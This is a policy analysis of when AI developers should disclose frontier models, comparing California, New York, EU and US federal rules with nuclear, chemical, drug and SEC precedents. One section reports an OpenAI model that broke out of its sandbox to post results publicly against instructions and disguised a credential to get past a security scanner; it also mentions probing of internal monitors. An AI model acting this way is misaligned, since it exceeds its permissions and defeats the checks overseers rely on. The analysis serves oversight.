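The guide recommends that a company report on the means, motive and opportunity for harm, a framework borrowed from criminal investigation, both for the model and for employees who might misuse it. Evidence of the model's means includes the share of the company's real software tasks that it can complete. Motive includes any worrying behaviour that staff have seen, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. Opportunity covers the model's permissions and the monitoring around it. According to the guide, arguments based on a lack of means will probably weaken as models improve,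 so a company may need to replace a safety case that relied on them last year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model differently, as one that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This would make a better trigger than extensive use, because it is easier to date a model's first privileged task than the point at which its use becomes extensive.

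Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some of the most useful items are simple. A company could report whether its models usually work for seconds, hours or days without human direction, what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Outside testers can find problems the company missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

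They suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The phrase "major update" has the same difficulty as "substantially modified", but with the 90-day limit, a company can't put off reporting indefinitely by calling every update minor. Benchmarks are becoming less informative as the best models approach the maximum score, which makes the questions about permissions and human review more important.

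### Reporting on AI that builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants companies to report on how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the group's proposal on 26 October. The proposal would give the federal government a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, decides how the government will deal with developers. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, one task force member is reviewing how companies could give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Those warnings would cover problems, while a duty to report on AI-assisted research would also cover internal use that goes to plan.

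Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) defines deployment to include internal use. It proposes a disclosure duty for developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, modelled on the reports that public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would also have to file within four business days of a material change.

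The August blueprint gives priority to figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the model's output that a human examines. Companies' own estimates of how much researcher time they save are only a supplement. This is sensible because computing logs are harder to adjust than a staff survey. The reports would also cover whether human oversight is meaningful. One test is whether the volume and speed of output prevent supervisors from checking each action properly.

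The blueprint is inconsistent about when the four days for reporting begin. In one place they run from the company's discovery of a material change, and in a summary table they run from the change itself. If automated work doubled on 1 May and managers noticed on 1 June, the report would be due a month later under the first version. The second version has a good case because computing logs would show the change as it happened. The blueprint also sets no threshold for a material change. A rule could set one, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research computing that runs without human direction.

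A report on research automation wouldn't replace a report on a particular model, because a company could use a dangerous new model for security work without changing how much of its research it automates. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover such models through the developer's safety framework, which would have to state when the company will notify federal authorities. The developer would still write its own trigger, as California developers do for modified models, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the framework.

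### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes in unusual detail how the company stopped and restarted internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests hadn't predicted.

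In one case, staff tested the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted the results.

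In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after spotting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote openly that this was to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions and can stop a session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI knew of no serious evasion of the safeguards. These are the company's own judgements,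 and it doesn't give dates for the model's first use or for the pause.

The GitHub post was public throughout. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from a model made by Anthropic. Outsiders built on the result but could not tell from the post that the model had broken out of its sandbox, so the post alone would not have helped a regulator much either.

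How would the possible triggers have worked here?

A report at first internal use would have given officials early warning that the model existed and could work for long periods. But the test results in the report would have falsely reassured them, because the tests missed the behaviour that led to the pause. The company therefore also needs to update the report when experience with the model contradicts the test results.

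The GitHub case happened during an evaluation, which raises another problem for a first-use trigger. If the company had run this test before staff used the model for real work, a rule that starts with such use might not have applied yet. This strengthens the case for treating a company's approval of a checkpoint for any use with tools on its own systems, including in a sandbox, as the trigger. A single flaw can let a model out of a sandbox, and a more capable model is more likely to find it.

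"Limited" use may or may not be extensive enough to require a risk review under the state laws. The quarterly summary could have reached California before the public account, for example 19 days earlier if it was due on 1 July. But a company might describe the episode in one sentence, and the state would have no test data to judge it by.

The pause would make a good trigger for disclosure because it has a date in the access records and shows that the company's own staff thought the problem serious enough to stop work. Under the guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a significant unforeseen safety incident should already lead to a new safety case within 14 days. A regulator told before access resumes could also still ask for another test or narrower permissions. OpenAI's public account came weeks after that point.

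A company might avoid pausing so that it doesn't have to report. To reduce this risk, the first notice could be a few lines long, and the law could adopt the principle in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint that no developer faces a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The duty should also cover companies that find similar behaviour and decide not to pause, so that companies don't face more paperwork for being careful.

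### Ordinary research and trade secrets

Most experiments at AI companies have nothing to do with public safety. A researcher might train dozens of model variants in a week to see how a small change affects performance. Reporting each one would waste the company's time and teach the regulator very little. Kwon and Casper accept that it is hard to separate use from testing, because a model that helps with research is doing useful work and being tested at once. A rule broad enough to avoid loopholes could discourage useful experiments.

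The reporting guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy avoids much of this burden. Fixing a bug or adding one tool doesn't bring a system into scope. When a company has several similar models, it can report on the riskiest and explain why the same argument covers the others. It can also cite recent test results instead of repeating the tests. Someone who trains 50 harmless variants would probably report on none of them.

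"Helpful-only" models are a harder case. They count as riskier under the guide because they have fewer safeguards, but safety researchers need them to find out what a system can do. Requiring a separate report for every helpful-only variant would put much of the burden on safety research. One report could cover all of them if it described who has access and where they run. A new report would be required when someone uses one for work outside testing.

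Testing is the largest remaining burden. Charnock and colleagues concede that the benchmarks they recommend need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably, but they reply that companies already report these scores when they release models. This is a fair answer for a model on its way to release, since the company would only be running the tests earlier. It is less convincing for internal models that would never have needed a public report, although a company that lets a model alter its training pipeline has its own reasons to know how capable the model is.

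As with notices before training, trade secrets are a more serious concern than paperwork. A competitor could learn from a report that a company had found a profitable internal use for its models, or had moved most of its computing power to automated research. Rivals might respond to news of such a move by automating their own research faster, which could do harm beyond the company. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues would keep public versions general and give the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. A company could also report relative figures. Saying publicly that internal use had grown by half since the last report would reveal less than giving the number of chips.

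Governments already handle secrets of this kind. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies send detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing. Kwon and Casper use these examples to show that regulators can check sensitive work without publishing it, although they accept that building a secure system with expert staff takes effort.

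Some details need more protection than ordinary trade secrets. A description of how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee, so the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends sending it to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. Its guide also raises the possibility that a misbehaving AI system could read a published report and learn how its monitors work. This concern seems reasonable, given that OpenAI's model worked out how to get a credential past a scanner.

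Keeping a report confidential can't remove the risk that it will hurt the company's reputation with the regulator. Charnock and colleagues admit that a report may alarm officials, for example if it says that a model works for days without supervision. But a company shouldn't be able to withhold a report because it would worry the people whose job is to assess the risk.

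## Limited access, general release and announcement

A duty to report becomes much easier to enforce once someone outside the company has the model, because they can confirm the date. The state laws and the EU's Code of Practice both require their main reports on individual models at about this point. But a company can give a model to one bank, to 50 partners or to everyone, and the rules differ on which of these counts as a release.

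### What "deploy" means in California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as giving a third party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The access doesn't have to be public or paid, and there is no minimum number of users. A company that lets a single bank use an unannounced model has therefore deployed it and must publish a transparency report.

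For a smaller developer, this report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company, which is little more than a product page would contain. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

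A company can meet the deadline by publishing the report at the same time as it opens access to the model. The report may help customers and researchers, but it comes too late for anyone to ask for another test before release.

A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction works for details such as how a model finds software flaws, but it works badly when the developer wants to keep the model's existence secret, because publishing any report reveals it.

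The definition of "deploy" excludes access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose a security firm spends 600 hours in its first month testing a new model and 400 using it to repair its own software. Measured by hours, evaluation is the primary purpose, so no report is due. The next month, the firm spends 400 hours on testing and 600 on repairs. The statute leaves unclear whether the developer has now deployed the model, even though the developer did nothing new. A clearer rule would end the exception when the outside company first relies on the model's output in its own work.

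The same problem arises with government users. A developer that gives a federal agency a model to test hasn't deployed it. If the agency starts using the model to defend its own networks, the developer probably has deployed it, and California's public report would be due.

New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies this definition word for word, along with the timing and contents of the report. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill introduced in 2025 was broader. In the New York State Senate's copy, deploying a model included using it, so internal use could have counted as deployment. The amended law drops those words and covers internal use through confidential quarterly summaries instead.

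### The EU Model Report

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they place a model on the EU market. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that gave early access only to companies in the United States, for use there, would have to report to California but not yet to the AI Office.

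The Model Report goes to the regulator, so it can contain more than a public document could. In it, the developer has to justify its view that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This helps with timing because the developer lists the events that should prompt a new report before it has any reason to argue that one of them hasn't happened.

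If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days longer to submit the full report, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. For up to three weeks, customers may therefore have the model while the regulator has the company's conclusions but not all the evidence behind them.

### Bills that would put testing before release

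Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that Kwon and Casper examined. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and penalise deploying a model without complying by at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 73% of a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 0.7% for one with $50 billion, which might consider it worth paying to launch a month before a competitor.

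The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not specify how many days before release developers must hand over a model, so the amount of notice would depend on when officials asked for the model.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension.

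A company planning to release a model on 1 June would therefore have to hand it over by 2 May, or by 2 April to allow for an extension. It would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. This exception is sensible because a short-staffed agency could otherwise block a release by doing nothing, but it also means that dangerous models would be released if the agency lacked the staff to review them in time.

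Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but that it is unclear what form their work on AI will take.

### Government access under order 14409

Order 14409 asks for access before a model reaches outside partners. In the Federal Register's text, developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". News reports often simplify this, as when CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before public release. But partners can have a model for months, or permanently, without a public release. If the 30 days counted back from public release, the period might never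 have started for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to release generally.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government access on Monday and its partners access on Tuesday complies with the order.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. It found just one other notable difference in the signed version, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom agencies must consult. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) likewise calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

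Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 was probably a smaller loss for the government than it seems. Few companies would leave a finished model idle for three months, so a 90-day window would often have opened during training, when the government could have tested only a checkpoint. The signed order partly makes up for the loss by letting developers ask whether a model still "under development" counts as covered.

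But a developer can't answer that question alone, because under the order the benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified and the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. This is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be a serious flaw in a mandatory one, since a company could break the rule without being able to know that it applied.

Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing before the order. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which they were to provide major new models to the Commerce Department's standards institute before and after public release. The agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

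The Commerce Department's AI centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has since become a weaker source of information for the public. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, describes a centre with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Even if a developer gave it a model in good time, the public would learn nothing from the tests.

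### The unpublished White House framework

On 4 August 2026, the administration briefed AI companies on its framework for carrying out order 14409 and told them it wouldn't publish the framework. Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but that a source said neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined.

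The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it misses the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

Companies reportedly have to submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible, so that the government tests roughly what customers will get. This makes the results more reliable but delays them. In the earlier example, staff start using a checkpoint on day 80 and post-training ends on day 150. The government would receive a launch-ready model on about day 150, after 70 days of internal use. A full 30-day review would then delay the release from day 165 to day 180.

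The most unusual reported term concerns the company's own staff. During the review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It isn't clear whether this covers every copy of the model or only the one under review, in which case staff could keep using the same weights on other computers. If it covers every copy, the framework would restrict internal use more than any of the state laws do, although only for a month and after staff had already been using the model.

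A real ban on internal use would also discourage companies from taking part. A developer that relies on its newest model for research could lose a month of that work by submitting the model. Under a voluntary framework, it can avoid the loss by submitting the model for only a day, or not at all.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how many companies take part. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether one had taken place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry in the industry that companies that weren't at the August briefing may not know enough to volunteer. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a rival bill called the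 FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency where people can see and question it.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that doesn't volunteer a model now may reasonably expect the government to intervene later. That expectation gives the framework some force, but it doesn't set a fixed date for a report.

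The separate White House accord that companies signed in September does have deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Both are calendar dates for company processes, so a new model doesn't trigger either.

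### Claude Mythos Preview, date by date

Anthropic gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it 42 days later, on 7 April. The first outside partners got access between those dates, some weeks before the announcement, but the exact date is unclear. Anthropic published a discussion of the model's alignment risks (the risks of it pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) with the announcement, separate from the system card. The announcement also described access for about 40 organisations beyond the launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model in cyber defence.

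Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of commitments on managing severe risks. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff got access. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report when it publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than those in the report, but it didn't define public deployment.

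#### Two readings of "public deployment"

On the narrow reading, a company publicly deploys a model when members of the general public can use it. This is the ordinary meaning of "public". On this reading, Mythos Preview was never publicly deployed, so this clause required nothing of Anthropic, which published its discussion in April voluntarily.

On the broad reading, any access outside the company counts, so the discussion was due when the first partners got the model. By that standard, Anthropic published the discussion weeks late.

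Under the narrow reading, the policy would, oddly, have rules for models that stay inside the company and for models that anyone can use, but none for a model that goes to selected companies. Those companies may run software that much of the internet depends on, so a misaligned or stolen model could do a lot of damage there. Anthropic's own documents also tend to support the broad reading. The company explained why it was publishing its risk discussion by citing the duty that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model.

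Anthropic may have drafted that passage while still planning a general release, or adapted it from an earlier system card, without noticing what it implied for a limited release.

Anthropic could also argue that public deployment began on 7 April, when it widened access, which would put its discussion exactly on time. This is the hardest position to defend, because it is hard to see why 40 more selected organisations would count as the public if the first group didn't. If limited access can count as public deployment, it should have counted when the first partners got the model.

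#### The 30-day clause for internal models

A separate clause gave Anthropic 30 days to publish the same kind of discussion if it determined that a still-internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview met this test. Anthropic judged one category of risk from the model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk isn't significant if "significant" means large in absolute terms. But if it means a clear increase over public models, there is a good case that the clause applied, because Anthropic explains at length how the model changed the risks. A footnote limited the clause to risks from certain capability thresholds, but one of those thresholds concerned opportunities for an AI system to commit serious sabotage, and such opportunities can arise during internal use.

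Even if the clause applied, the deadline depended on when Anthropic decided that it did. The discussion was published on 7 April, which was on time if Anthropic decided on 8 March. If it decided on 24 February, the discussion was due on 26 March and was 12 days late. The policy set no deadline for making the decision, so a company with this rule could start using a model in February, decide in June that the model was covered, and still meet the deadline by publishing in July.

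Anthropic could easily have avoided this problem. It held a 24-hour review before giving staff access, so it could have made and recorded the decision at the end of that review.

Version 3.1 of the policy, published on 2 April, changed the comparison. It called for a discussion of a new internal model only if the model posed significant risks beyond those of models covered in an earlier Risk Report, whether or not those models were public. Suppose a company's riskiest public model scores 2 on some scale of risk, an internal model that it has already reported scores 5, and a new internal model scores 4. The old wording would call for a discussion of the new model if the difference between 2 and 4 is significant, but the new wording wouldn't, because the reported internal model scores higher.

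This is a sensible change for a disclosure rule because it compares the new model with what readers already know. It also lets one alarming report cover many later models that are slightly less risky. The change came after 26 March, so it couldn't have excused a report already overdue by that date.

### What the release rules would have required

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, and training Mythos Preview almost certainly took more than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law required no public report when staff began using the model. Whether it required one when the first partners got access depends on its exception for evaluation.

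Anthropic described some of the early access as a limited research programme for a small set of external customers. This wording leaves the purpose unclear, because "research" suggests evaluation while "customers" suggests use. The transparency report was due that day, weeks before the system card appeared, if the partners were mainly repairing their own software, but not if they were mainly testing the model for Anthropic. Determining which they were doing would require records of their work, which an outsider doesn't have.

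The table applies the release-based rules to all three dates, as if each had been in force.

| Rule | Status in spring 2026 | Staff start using the model | First partners get access | Announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | In force | No public report | Public report, unless access is mainly for evaluation | Nothing for the announcement itself |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not yet in force | As in California | As in California | As in California |
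| RAISE bill, as introduced | Replaced by the amended law | Probably counts as deployment | Already deployed | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Probably nothing | Model Report, if this places the model on the EU market | Nothing |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | Information if officials ask | Developer must already be complying | Nothing |
| Order 14409 | Not yet signed | Nothing | Voluntary government access up to 30 days earlier | Nothing |

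Suppose the first partners got access on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement. Under order 14409, the government's window could have opened as early as 15 February, nine days before staff had wide access, but Anthropic could have waited until 16 March. If the 30 days had been counted back from the announcement instead, the window would have opened on 8 March. The 90-day draft would have moved the earliest date to 17 December 2025, when the model may not have been ready to test.

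The EU's extra time would have been generous in this case. If access on 17 March placed the model on the EU market, and the AI Office accepted an interim report, the full Model Report wouldn't have been due until at least 7 April. The regulator could have received the full evidence the same day the public got the system card.

Under California's rule, attackers would have learned from a public report on 17 March that a model could find serious flaws in major operating systems, when the partners had only just begun to fix them. A confidential notice to the state would have avoided this, but SB 53 has no such option for its transparency report. Anthropic could have redacted the details, but even a heavily redacted report would have revealed that a new model existed and that some companies had it.

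### Announcement as a trigger

None of these rules starts a duty when a company announces a model, although the date of an announcement is the easiest to establish. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the date its first partners got access is still uncertain. Companies also tend to announce a model when they have test results to report.

If the duty starts at announcement, the company decides when it starts, and whether it starts at all. The danger from a model doesn't depend on whether it has been announced. If Anthropic had bound its partners to secrecy and said nothing publicly, they could have used Mythos Preview for a year without triggering the duty. The rule would also discourage early warnings, because a company that warned the public would have more paperwork than one that stayed silent.

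An announcement is also hard to define. A chief executive might hint at a new model in an interview, or a company might publish a result without naming the model that produced it. OpenAI announced that it had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about two months before it published its July 2026 account of pausing internal use. If a duty had covered public claims about what an unreleased model had done, OpenAI would have had to report on the model then. This would have been a good outcome, but OpenAI could have avoided reporting by withholding the proof.

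Leaks raise a similar problem, since a newspaper might reveal a model that the company refuses to discuss. If a credible news report triggered the duty to disclose, the company couldn't avoid it by keeping quiet. But journalists would then decide when the duty began, and companies that were better at keeping secrets would report later.

Announcement works better as a backup trigger for disclosure. If a company tells investors or the press that an unreleased model has an important new ability, it can send the regulator the same claim that day, with the test results behind it. This would add little work, because the company has already decided the claim is ready for outsiders.

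An announcement can also help check earlier dates. Readers know that Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February because Anthropic put the date in its system card. SB 53 requires only the release date. If it also required the dates of first internal use and first outside access, officials could compare them with what the company had told the state in confidence, and employees and partners could spot a false date.

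## How other fields decide when someone knows enough to report

A company can learn that its model is dangerous when it isn't training, releasing or announcing anything. Several older laws base the duty to report on what someone knows, and none of them requires a physical object to exist first. They cover inventions, chemicals, experimental drugs and news that moves share prices. The people who wrote these laws still had to decide whose knowledge counts and how sure that person must be.

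### Inventions useful in nuclear work

Section 151(c) of the US Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful for producing or using atomic energy or special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). The inventor must send the government a complete description within 180 days. The 180 days start when the inventor "first discovers or first has reason to believe" that the invention is useful in this way.

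The words "reason to believe" limit how long an inventor can delay a report by not considering whether one is due. Suppose a chemist gets results on 1 February that any specialist would connect with uranium enrichment, but makes the connection only on 1 June. The report is due by 31 July if the deadline is counted from the results, and by 28 November if it is counted from the day the chemist makes the connection. Counting from the results seems the better reading, though officials would have to show what the chemist should have concluded from them.

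Until 1961, the inventor had to report within 90 days of completing the invention or of discovering or having reason to believe that it was useful, whichever was later. Congress then dropped the completion date and allowed 180 days from knowledge alone. This made it harder to postpone a report by claiming that the work wasn't finished. The main weakness of a duty that starts when a company finishes training a model is that the company could postpone its report in the same way.

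An inventor can file a patent application within the 180 days instead of sending a report. The patent office must tell nuclear officials about any application that, in its opinion, discloses an invention of this kind. According to the USPTO, forwarding an application isn't a finding that the invention is useful, so the office can forward doubtful cases without deciding them. A similar rule could work for cloud providers and outside testers, who may see signs that a model is dangerous without being able to confirm it.

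A 180-day deadline would be far too slow for AI, since Anthropic's staff had wide access to Claude Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the public heard of it. "Useful" is also too low a standard, because almost any general-purpose model can help with some nuclear calculation. An inventor can usually describe an invention completely, but nobody can do that for a frontier model, whose developer may discover an ability a year after training. The section also leaves open which employee's knowledge counts when a company makes the discovery.

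### Chemicals that may cause harm

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately" inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information "which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA's *Substantial Risk Information* calls the provision self-implementing, so companies must report without waiting for the agency to ask.

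A company that obtains an alarming study has a duty to report it if a reasonable person would think the study supports the conclusion, even if the manager who read it found it unconvincing. The only exception in that sentence of the Act uses a stricter standard. A company can stay silent if it has "actual knowledge" that the EPA already has adequate information, so guessing that someone else has probably reported the risk isn't enough. An AI law could copy both standards almost word for word.

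The EPA has also made it harder to dispute what counts as a substantial risk. Its guidance, EPA (2003), lists effects such as cancer, birth defects and death, where the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. In a set of questions and answers, the EPA adds that the risk depends on how serious and how likely the effect is, and that the chemical's economic or social benefits don't count. This is sensible, because benefits matter when deciding what to do about a danger but don't justify keeping quiet about it. Under the same rule, an AI developer couldn't withhold a finding by arguing that the model's value in repairing software outweighs its value to attackers.

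The Act has a separate section on manufacturing and processing notices, listed in the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2023). A company must normally notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make a new chemical. This event trigger exempts chemicals made only in small quantities for research. Section 8(e) has no research exemption in the sentence that creates the duty. A laboratory can therefore make many experimental compounds without notice, but may still have to report one that turns out to be dangerous. An AI company that trains 50 small variants in a week could work under the same arrangement.

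The research exemption depends on quantity, though, so it suits model weights as poorly as the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test does. Experts can also agree more easily on the evidence for chemicals. If a compound causes tumours in rats, toxicologists have established ways to estimate the danger to people. Evaluators who agree that a model can write a working exploit may still disagree about how much harm it would do, since that depends on who gets access and what tools they already have.

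Section 8(e) does not specify a number of days, and a company can delay reporting by calling the evidence inconclusive and ordering another study. Like other rules triggered by knowledge, it also gives a company a reason not to look for evidence.

### Laboratory findings and drug trials

Rules on US drug trials make it harder to avoid looking at evidence. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must promptly review all safety information it receives from any source, including unpublished papers and foreign regulators. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, an online copy of the regulation, gives two deadlines for reporting the sponsor's findings to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

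A drug's sponsor must report most serious risks within 15 calendar days after determining that the information qualifies. This duty covers findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that the drug causes cancer or birth defects, even if someone else ran the tests and no patient has been harmed. It is the closest precedent for reporting the results of AI evaluations.

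Sponsors have 7 days from "initial receipt" of the information to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. In these urgent cases, the clock starts when the information arrives, not when the sponsor decides that it qualifies for reporting. If a sponsor receives a worrying animal study on 1 March and decides on 20 March that it qualifies, the report is due by 4 April, 15 days after the decision. If the sponsor instead learns on 1 March of an unexpected death that the drug may have caused, the report is due by 8 March, however long the internal discussion takes.

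The 15-day clock originally ran from receipt as well. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010) changed day zero to the day of the sponsor's determination. For a serious and unexpected reaction in a trial, FDA explains, this is the day the sponsor hears from the investigator, the doctor running the trial at a given site. So the sponsor gets no extra time to think in the most common case. FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, a web page for sponsors, still describes the 15 days as running from initial receipt. A sponsor that followed the web page would only report early, but the mismatch shows how easily a summary can misstate when a clock starts.

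The FDA originally proposed to start the clock when the sponsor had a minimum set of data: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a suspected reaction. One commenter objected that collecting all of it could cause a significant delay. The FDA dropped the idea because sponsors usually have these facts readily available in a trial, and it told sponsors to actively seek any missing information. An AI law that started its clock only when a company had a complete test report would risk the same delay, and AI companies' records are less standardised.

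The 2010 rule also made a reaction count as serious if either the investigating doctor or the sponsoring company thinks it is, so the company can't overrule the doctor on this point. The equivalent for AI would be to let an outside tester's judgement start the duty to disclose even if the developer disagreed.

Sponsors must report reactions that the investigator brochure (the document telling doctors about the drug's known effects) doesn't list, so some commenters warned that sponsors might avoid reports by filling the brochure with long lists of possible reactions. The FDA replied that this would be inappropriate, and that a predicted reaction still counts as unexpected until someone has observed it with that particular drug. By the same logic, a developer whose system card warned that future models might find zero-day vulnerabilities would still have to report the first model that found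 one.

The FDA wanted to get useful reports faster and receive fewer uninformative ones. Under the old rules, sponsors may have over-reported events that the drug probably hadn't caused, and the agency described uninterpretable reports as "noise" that could delay its discovery of real dangers. The new rule requires evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event, but not proof, and sponsors can deny that a report is an admission. Both features would help with AI companies that worry about lawsuits.

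The analogy with AI is weakest before the report is made. A drug sponsor already has a file with the FDA, so each safety report adds to what officials know about the drug. An AI developer's first report on a dangerous ability may be the first time officials hear of the model. Drug trials also often have a control group, which helps the sponsor tell whether the drug caused a reaction. A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers tried, so a low score can mean that the model is safe or that nobody gave it the right tools.

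### Cyber incidents at public companies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) starts its disclosure deadline running latest of all. A company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) stresses that the deadline runs from that decision, "not discovery of such incident". If a company discovers a breach on a Monday and decides exactly three weeks later that it is material, it must disclose the breach by that Friday, 25 days after discovery.

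The SEC tried to limit this by requiring companies to make the determination "without unreasonable delay". This was softer than the wording it first proposed, and it sets no maximum time. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* points out that the rule doesn't let a company hold back a disclosure because an investigation is ongoing. But an investigation can still be a reason the company hasn't decided whether the incident is material, and an outsider can't easily tell when that delay becomes unreasonable.

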